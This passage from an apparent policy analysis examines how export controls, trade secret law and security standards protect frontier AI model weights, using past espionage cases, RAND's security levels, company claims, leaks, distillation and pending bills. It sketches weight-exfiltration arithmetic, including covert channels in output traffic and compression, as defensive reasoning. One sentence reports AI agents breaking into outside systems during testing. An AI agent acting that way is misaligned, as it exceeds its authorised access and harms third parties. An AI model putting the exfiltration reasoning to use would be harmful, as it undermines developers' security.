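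Most of these objections are much weaker for weights than for access. If Anthropic sent the weights of Fable 5 to a laboratory in Shanghai, it would be transferring a complete and usable file, which fits the ordinary meaning of "export" as well as any other transfer of software does. The department's old opinions would not apply, and the regulation on military intelligence would fit a Chinese recipient reasonably well. Whether weights meet the definition of technology would still be arguable, since it is unclear what other item they help to "use", but the AI Diffusion Rule had already classified them as technology.

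A more durable control would need a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use 0Y521, an existing holding category for newly controlled items, and set technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies could then work out for themselves whether their weights were covered, as Mak's employer could by reading the Munitions List.

### What an export ban does for security

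An export control forbids a transfer and sets penalties for making one, which for willful violations of the 2018 act can reach 20 years in prison. The June letter required a licence before any foreign person received the models, but it did not restrict how Anthropic stored the weights. The company could have kept them on a poorly guarded server in California without violating the order. At the end of June it made commitments about misuse of the models and cooperation over releases, but published accounts of those commitments do not mention protecting the weights from theft.

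A ban still has some effect on security. A company that must keep a file from foreign persons has to know where its copies are and who can open them, which also makes theft harder. The ban also gives the company more reason to prevent its own staff from sending the file to the wrong place. The department can attach security conditions to a licence, but a developer with no foreign staff working on the weights and no servers abroad would not need a licence, so those conditions would not apply.

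If a foreign intelligence service hacked an American server and copied model weights, it would have no export licence, so prosecutors could add an export offence to the charges for hacking and trade secret theft. The United States probably could not arrest the hackers, and the developer would presumably not count as the exporter unless it had helped or knowingly allowed the transfer. The law is more effective against an employee, whom the FBI can arrest at an airport, as it did Mak's brother.

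The EAR's provision on encrypted storage abroad is also less useful for weights than for drawings, because a server normally has to decrypt weights before it can run the model. The provision would cover an encrypted backup copy in Ireland but not a data center there that ran the model for customers.

### Technology control plans at an AI company

Exporters usually implement the ban on transfers through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades. Just Security lists the elements that the Commerce Department looks for: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. The department looks for these measures to prevent unlicensed releases, but several would also hinder a thief.

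The plans matter because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that employee's home country, known as a deemed export. It is unclear what would count as a release of model weights. An engineer would learn almost nothing from seeing a few thousand of the weights on a screen, but could run the whole model after copying the file. A sensible plan would therefore restrict who can copy or move the weights more tightly than who can run tests on them.

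To write its plan, a company would normally list what is controlled, find out where it is, and match each role to the access it needs. It would then check each foreign employee against the licence rules for their nationality. The following example applies Just Security's graded approach to a hypothetical developer whose weights the department has placed under a licence requirement.

| Role | Access | Screening | Licence for a foreign employee |
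|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | The public model, like any customer | Immigration status and government watch lists | None, unless the order also covers use of the model, as in June 2026 |
| Researcher testing an unreleased model for weapons knowledge | Questions and answers, all logged | Closer review of foreign contacts, travel and finances | Possibly, because an answer may itself be controlled |
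| Engineer who moves weights between data centers | The file itself | The most rigorous review, repeated over time | Yes |
| Engineer who repairs cooling equipment | None | Immigration status and government watch lists | None |

Defense contractors have no close equivalent to a model that generates controlled information on request, because the contents of a drawing are fixed. A chemist testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent might receive an answer that counts as export-controlled technology, even if the model and its weights do not. Companies in other industries log who accessed stored files, but Just Security recommends that AI companies instead log the inputs and outputs of their internal models.

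Nobody can be sure in advance which export regime a model's answer will fall under, and this is a particular problem for employees who are Chinese nationals. The State Department's policy is to deny licences to release ITAR technical data to Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to exclude them from some weapons tests. For technology under the EAR, some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals. The company must apply for a licence for each person separately, enclose a resume, and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

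AI companies rely heavily on these people. Just Security cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. Some of them have since become citizens or permanent residents and need no licence.

For now, a developer that adopts a plan for its weights is mostly preparing for a control that might return. It may already need a plan for chip designs, source code or test results that are themselves controlled. A plan based on nationality has the same weakness as a citizenship rule for clearances, since it would not have excluded Mak or Chung.

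### The Google files that Linwei Ding copied

The prosecution of Linwei Ding is the best test so far of how trade secret law treats an AI company's files. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software behind its AI data centers. According to the federal indictment, he copied internal documents for about a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted material from them into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files.

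The trade secrets in the charges described how Google trains and runs its models, but none was a set of model weights. They covered the design of Google's AI chips, the machines it builds from them, a network card that links the machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese startup offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. Ding later founded his own company in China and told investors that he could reproduce and improve on Google's computing platform.

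Google had far more protection than Boeing had for the papers in Chung's binders. It had guards, cameras and badge readers, and its network required two-factor authentication. It limited access to sensitive information, made staff sign confidentiality agreements, and ran software that monitored and logged data leaving the network. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying through Notes.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any company material. Google took no further action until late December, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a startup. It then searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage also showed a colleague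 scanning Ding's badge at the office, which made it look as though he was at work in the United States.

Google's logs had held the evidence for more than a year, but nobody had looked for it. Screening Ding when Google hired him would probably not have helped, because the job offer from China came three years later. Repeated checks on outside work and long trips abroad would have been more likely to catch him.

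Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, in March 2024. A later indictment added economic espionage, the offence for which Chung went to prison, alleging that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. His lawyers argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could see them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, which were all the counts he faced. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to ten.

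The verdict suggests that a company can share information widely among its own staff and still keep it a trade secret, which matches the low standard the Ninth Circuit set in Chung's case. Ding was convicted without an export charge, which suggests that prosecutors don't need one to punish the theft of AI technology.

### Weights compared with Ding's files

The case for treating weights as trade secrets is at least as strong as it was for the documents Ding took. The legal definition covers all forms of technical information, and a developer could easily prove that weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, are valuable because competitors lack them. Selling access to a model does not disclose its weights, because customers see only the model's answers. The hardest requirement to meet would be that the developer took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret,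 which a court might doubt if hundreds of employees could download them without leaving a record.

Ding's documents could help a rival build a computing system and train many models over several years, but the rival would still need engineers, chips and money. Someone who stole finished weights could use the model almost at once on suitable hardware, though the file would not contain instructions for training a better one. Weights would also have been harder to disguise as notes, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, far more than anyone could paste into a document.

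Trade secret law protects weights only against improper methods of getting them. It allows a competitor to train an equally good model independently, and it allows reverse engineering. Distillation is therefore a harder case than theft, because the competitor trains on the model's answers and never obtains the weights. The developer would have to argue that the competitor broke the terms of service or used some other improper means. Export law also fits distillation poorly, because an ordinary answer from the model is not usually controlled technology.

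### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its weights gives up both trade secret and export control protection, as a company does when it posts its own technical drawing online. The weights are no longer secret, and the EAR exclude most published technology and software. The AI Diffusion Rule followed the same principle and covered only closed weights. Copyright or licence terms may still limit what users do with published weights, but they do not make them confidential again.

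Publication is also irreversible in practice. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are out, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Chips are one of the few candidates, since anyone who has the weights still needs hardware to run them.

The law is less clear when someone other than the owner publishes the weights. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The owner in such a case can sue whoever leaked the file, but it may have no trade secret left to enforce against strangers who found it online. Under export law, the leaker could still face charges for the original release if the weights were controlled at the time. It is unsettled whether everyone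 who later shared the file would also be an exporter. Mak's conference talks raised a similar question, which the Ninth Circuit did not have to answer.

Other companies' published models reduce what export control and trade secret law can protect. The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 the US government's AI testing center judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The US cannot use export law to recall those weights. If closed models keep that lead, a ban on exporting their weights protects roughly six months' advantage, and a developer whose weights were stolen in the first weeks after training would lose most of it.

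## How well AI companies protect unclassified weights

You can tell little about how well a company guards a file from the fact that it is unclassified, as the gap between Boeing's precautions and Google's showed. An AI company can guard its weights more closely than any law requires. A good way to judge its protection is by which attackers it could stop.

### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, introduced a scale of five security levels. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND describes by staff, time and money. The last column below is a rough judgment, because the defense rules do not specify an attacker so precisely.

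| Level | Attacks the company should be able to stop | Approximate resources behind the attack | Closest defense rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic requirements of CMMC Level 1 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SP 800-171 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Parts of SP 800-171, such as log reviews |
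| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SP 800-172, and the NISP for classified systems |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No close equivalent |

An assessor can count how many of SP 800-171's 110 requirements a contractor meets, but a contractor that meets all of them could still lose its drawings to a patient foreign intelligence service. RAND's scale is harder to score because a company reaches a level only if it would probably defeat the class of attacker that defines that level.

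The NISP is meant to counter foreign intelligence services, and its isolated networks, background checks and inspections suit that purpose. But a cleared company may have failed to stop an insider, Chi Mak, from copying classified documents, and SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

Nobody has reached SL5 for a frontier model. Some of the people behind the scale wrote in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. They want the government to pay first for small prototype data centers, which would run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale facilities would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and only vetted people needed to run them could enter.

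The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since been turning the top level into a more detailed standard. Developers would need it well before they needed the protection, because they cannot easily add shielding, special hardware or separate networks to a data center that is already running.

### What the companies claim

Anthropic has published the most specific claims about how it protects weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a security standard with more than 100 controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It designed the standard mainly to stop criminals and other skilled non-state attackers, and excluded the most capable states and sophisticated insiders. The standard was close to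 RAND's SL3, except that it left out some insider threats.

OpenAI described some of its security measures in 2024, including requiring several people to approve access to stored research weights and limiting which internet addresses its research systems could contact. But the Institute for Progress complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both accounts can be true, because a company can describe its current measures without promising to apply them, or stronger ones, to more dangerous models.

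Google DeepMind ties its plans to RAND's scale. According to the same essay, it planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop cybercrime groups or insiders. The company's framework recommended higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

These statements date from 2024 and 2025. All three companies have since released much more capable models, and companies often rewrite such policies, so a promise from 2025 is weak evidence of how well a company guards its newest weights.

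### What outsiders have checked

There is little outside evidence of how well AI companies protect their weights. The companies hold ordinary commercial security certifications for their services, but the auditors who grant them do not test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. Nobody has published audits of AI developers like the inspector general's audits of defense contractors.

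The harshest outside assessment came from the consultancy Gladstone AI in April 2025. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, reports that the consultancy found the leading labs' security to be like Swiss cheese, and credits it with unusual inside access. Gladstone's examples included attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, and one that reconstructed a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use. The first is sabotage and the second reveals only a model's design, so neither involves stealing a frontier model's weights. Arnold also thinks Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important intellectual property, including weights, but no public case confirms this.

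*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' disclosures in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. These incidents are only indirect evidence about weight security. A company that cannot keep its own software from reaching the internet may also have trouble keeping weights from leaving its systems, but companies test agents on different systems from those that store weights, and sometimes give agents internet access on purpose.

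Better checks may be coming. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so. *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*, an Associated Press report published by New Jersey 101.5, adds that this would include desks, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI quickly made the same commitment. The evaluators would mainly monitor safety practices, but they could also learn a good deal about who can reach the weights, though each would also be another insider for the company to vet.

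### Known thefts and leaks of weights

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a leading American model's weights. The known cases involve smaller companies or people who already had permission to hold the weights.

In October 2022, intruders broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, and the weights of its image model were soon circulating on file-sharing sites. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older model that the customer had received for early access. Defense companies also lose files through partners, as Meta and Mistral did.

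In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the incident from the press more than a year later. Other intrusions could also have been kept secret, and companies may have failed to detect some.

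### Ro Khanna's letters

On September 30, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get illegal access to their weights, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He also asked how the companies defended against such attempts. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model, and that a country's security had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

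Answers to Khanna's questions would fill much of the gap in the evidence, because the number of known attempts would help show whether few thefts are known because defenses are good or because spies have little interest. But none of the five companies appears to have published a reply, and they did not immediately answer Reuters either.

An earlier exchange suggests that voluntary answers may be incomplete. In August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. Both companies answered, but Casar judged that neither had been open enough (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Congress may soon press harder. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs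 have promised to investigate AI companies. The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

### Copying weights and distillation

The theft American developers complain about most is distillation. A rival opens accounts, often under false names, and sends the developer's model many questions. It collects the answers, including worked solutions to problems in mathematics or programming, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival's model has different weights from the original, and may match it in the areas the questions covered but fall short elsewhere.

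Politicians sometimes treat distillation and weight theft as the same thing. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* describes a bill against attacks that copy components such as weights, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, calls the practice "model extraction, or distillation". The two do overlap a little. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini worked out the last layer of two small, old OpenAI models from their answers for under $20. But the method did not reveal the rest of the weights, so it fell far short of taking a whole frontier model.

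| | Copying the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival needs | A way into the developer's systems, or an insider | Customer accounts and a budget for questions |
| What the rival gets | The same model | A new model with some of the same abilities |
| Further training | None | A lot, which requires chips and engineers |
| Useful defenses | Limits on access, isolated systems, slow outgoing links | Identity checks on customers, detection of suspicious patterns, limits on use |

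Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that White House official Michael Kratsios claimed to have evidence that the Chinese startup Moonshot had improperly used American models to build its Kimi K3. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against other Chinese companies, and China denies that its developers used distillation unfairly. Even if all the accusations are true, they are not evidence that anyone stole the American companies' weights.

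A state can acquire technology by whichever method is easiest. Lohn told a congressional commission that China's leaders seem to see hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, along with others such as buying data from brokers (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). If distillation gives Chinese developers most of what they want, the lack of known weight thefts may partly reflect weak demand for stolen weights.

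Congress has begun to treat distillation as a separate problem. The BLADE Act, described in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), would have the executive branch identify the foreign organizations behind illegal distillation. It would not require developers to protect their weights better.

### A trillion weights and 300,000 pages

If a scan of each of Chung's 300,000 pages took 50 kilobytes, the collection would come to 15 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, about 67 times as much.

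| | Chung's pages, scanned (15 gigabytes) | Model weights (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| At 10 gigabits a second, a fast data center link | 12 seconds | About 13 minutes |
| At 1 megabyte a second | About 4 hours | 11.6 days |

A thief could copy a model's weights in minutes over a fast link, but would need more than 11 days if the developer held outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic limits outgoing data for this reason. The same limit would do much less to protect drawings, because a thief could still copy them overnight.

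The size of a model's weights protects them only if someone limits outgoing data and monitors the traffic. In 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes, more than half the size of this model, from the Navy contractor's ordinary company network. A thief can also shrink the file to half a byte per weight, at which many models still work fairly well. That would cut the slow transfer to under six days.

A developer cannot cut off outgoing traffic completely, because its customers need answers. If a service sends 100 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, its outgoing traffic totals 200 gigabytes a day. A hacker who hid stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic would extract 2 gigabytes a day and need 500 days to copy a 1-terabyte model, which would be well out of date by then. A limit on outgoing traffic does not need to be perfect if it delays the hacker for longer than the developer's lead lasts.

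Network limits don't stop someone inside the data center from copying weights to a drive and carrying it out. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, whereas Chung had to carry about 300,000 pages out of the building over many years. To guard against this kind of theft, a company can restrict who enters the server rooms, search people as they leave, and use machines that block the copying of weights to removable drives.

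Weights have other advantages for a defender. An engineer can memorize the important parts of a drawing and describe them in a lecture, as Chung did with the space shuttle, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. A machine shop needs its customer's drawing to make the part, while most people, including most of the developer's own staff, can use a model without holding its weights. A developer can therefore keep the file in a few places and let very few people copy it, which no defense company could do with its working drawings. AI engineers also have no obvious reason to take the weights home.

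Developers do not always use that last advantage fully. They run popular models in many data centers, some owned by cloud companies, and each site needs a copy of the weights. Encryption protects a stored copy better than one in use, and some researchers need more direct access than ordinary staff.

Stolen weights are easier to use than stolen engineering documents. A foreign engineer with one of Chung's specifications still had to understand it, find the materials and build something, and he might have lacked important pages. A copy of the weights is complete and works immediately. It also needs less hardware than people may expect. Eight high-end chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can hold about 1.1 terabytes, so one large server could just about run the model for a few users. A state would need far more chips to serve millions of people, but it might not need them to find flaws in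 a rival's software.

### Duties that apply without classification

Some governments already impose duties on AI developers even without a classification marking or a government contract. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff.

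SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a company could describe modest measures in its framework and comply. But it must follow that framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A defense contractor that assesses itself is in a similar position, because it risks a False Claims Act case if it lies, but it has SP 800-171 to measure itself against. The AI company can also withhold details that would help an attacker, so outsiders cannot fully judge what it has promised.

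The law requires a developer to report unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This duty would not cover a case in which a foreign state stole a model and used it quietly.

The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must specify which kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to EU officials within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

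The EU code's minimum is thus close to SL3. It does not require protection against the most capable states, and reports of breaches go to officials rather than the public. It is still the closest thing to a security standard for the weights themselves that now applies to the leading American developers.

Illinois may add the outside check that California lacks. Mills reports that the state's July 2026 law includes third-party audits of frontier developers, and that its first requirements take effect in January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company requires two people to approve access to the weights, though this will depend largely on how closely the law requires auditors to examine security.

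### Proposals for binding standards

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways in which the government or the industry could strengthen security at AI developers.

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk models | High, and possibly enough against states | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
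| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Developers that want help | Low | Low |

Under the first approach, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect developers, stage its own attacks on their systems and suspend their operations. The second resembles section 1513, which covers the AI that the Defense Department buys. The fourth is closest to current federal policy, since the June 2026 directives offer developers help without requiring them to take it. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one approach for all circumstances. They think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter ones if the risk is smaller.

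The best known bill before Congress would not create such a standard. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the American AI Security Act in September 2026 and introduced it on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to let the NSA examine powerful models before release, for up to 30 days with one possible extension. The reviewers would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Their findings would show which models most need protection, but MeriTalk mentions no requirement that developers protect them, and a spy could steal the weights during the review.

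Other bills come closer to weight security:

- The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would make large developers explain how they secure nonpublic weights. Roll Call reports that licensed outside auditors would check compliance twice a year, and that violations could cost up to $1 million a day.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about theft of or unauthorized access to weights within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Unlike SB 53, it would not wait for someone to be hurt.
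- The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI. The text on congress.wiki covers weights, insider threats, staff vetting and even a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government facility. Developers would not have to follow the guide.

None of these has become law. The Great American AI Act was split up, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. That bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single federal law. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it in November to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

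Some proposals would not require Congress to act first. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 30, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private businesses. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, citing the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff inside contractors' plants to watch weapons being made. Government agencies would also sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, as the Energy Department already does for nuclear facilities.

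Arnold proposes the strictest controls for the most dangerous models: government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats these models as state secrets. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. His plan would apply the NISP's methods to private weights, but classification would also damage public service and recruitment.

### Objections from cost, competition and power

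The Institute for Progress essay gives two reasons why AI developers may spend too little on security, although people who favor light regulation argue that developers already have every reason to protect their most valuable asset. First, a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want. Second, a company that spends heavily when its rivals do not may fall behind them. A binding standard would help with the second problem because every American competitor would have to pay, but it would not bind Chinese competitors.

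Cost is a weaker objection for AI developers than it was for defense suppliers. An estimated cost of $593,800 for a small contractor that needs outside certification helped stop CMMC's second phase. The same sum would be about 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the House draft's $500 million threshold, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive. There are also far fewer frontier developers than machine shops, so inspectors could visit them all. Cost is a stronger objection to SL5, because its facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and few companies would build them without public money.

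Delay may worry the companies more than the cost. Researchers who need two approvals and an isolated machine for each experiment will run fewer experiments. Mitch and colleagues also warn that very strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Making the requirements stricter for more dangerous models would spare most small firms. The Institute for Progress essay suggests developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later when to use them. This would avoid most of the delay in the meantime, but it would not make today's weights any safer.

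Another worry is what the government might do with its new powers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects the state to take more control, but fears that this could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid creating a regulator that could easily be misused, and rules that put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A rule about how developers store and copy their weights would raise this concern less than most, because it need not give officials any say over who may use a model or when the company may release it. The American AI Security Act would give them that say without requiring better security for weights.
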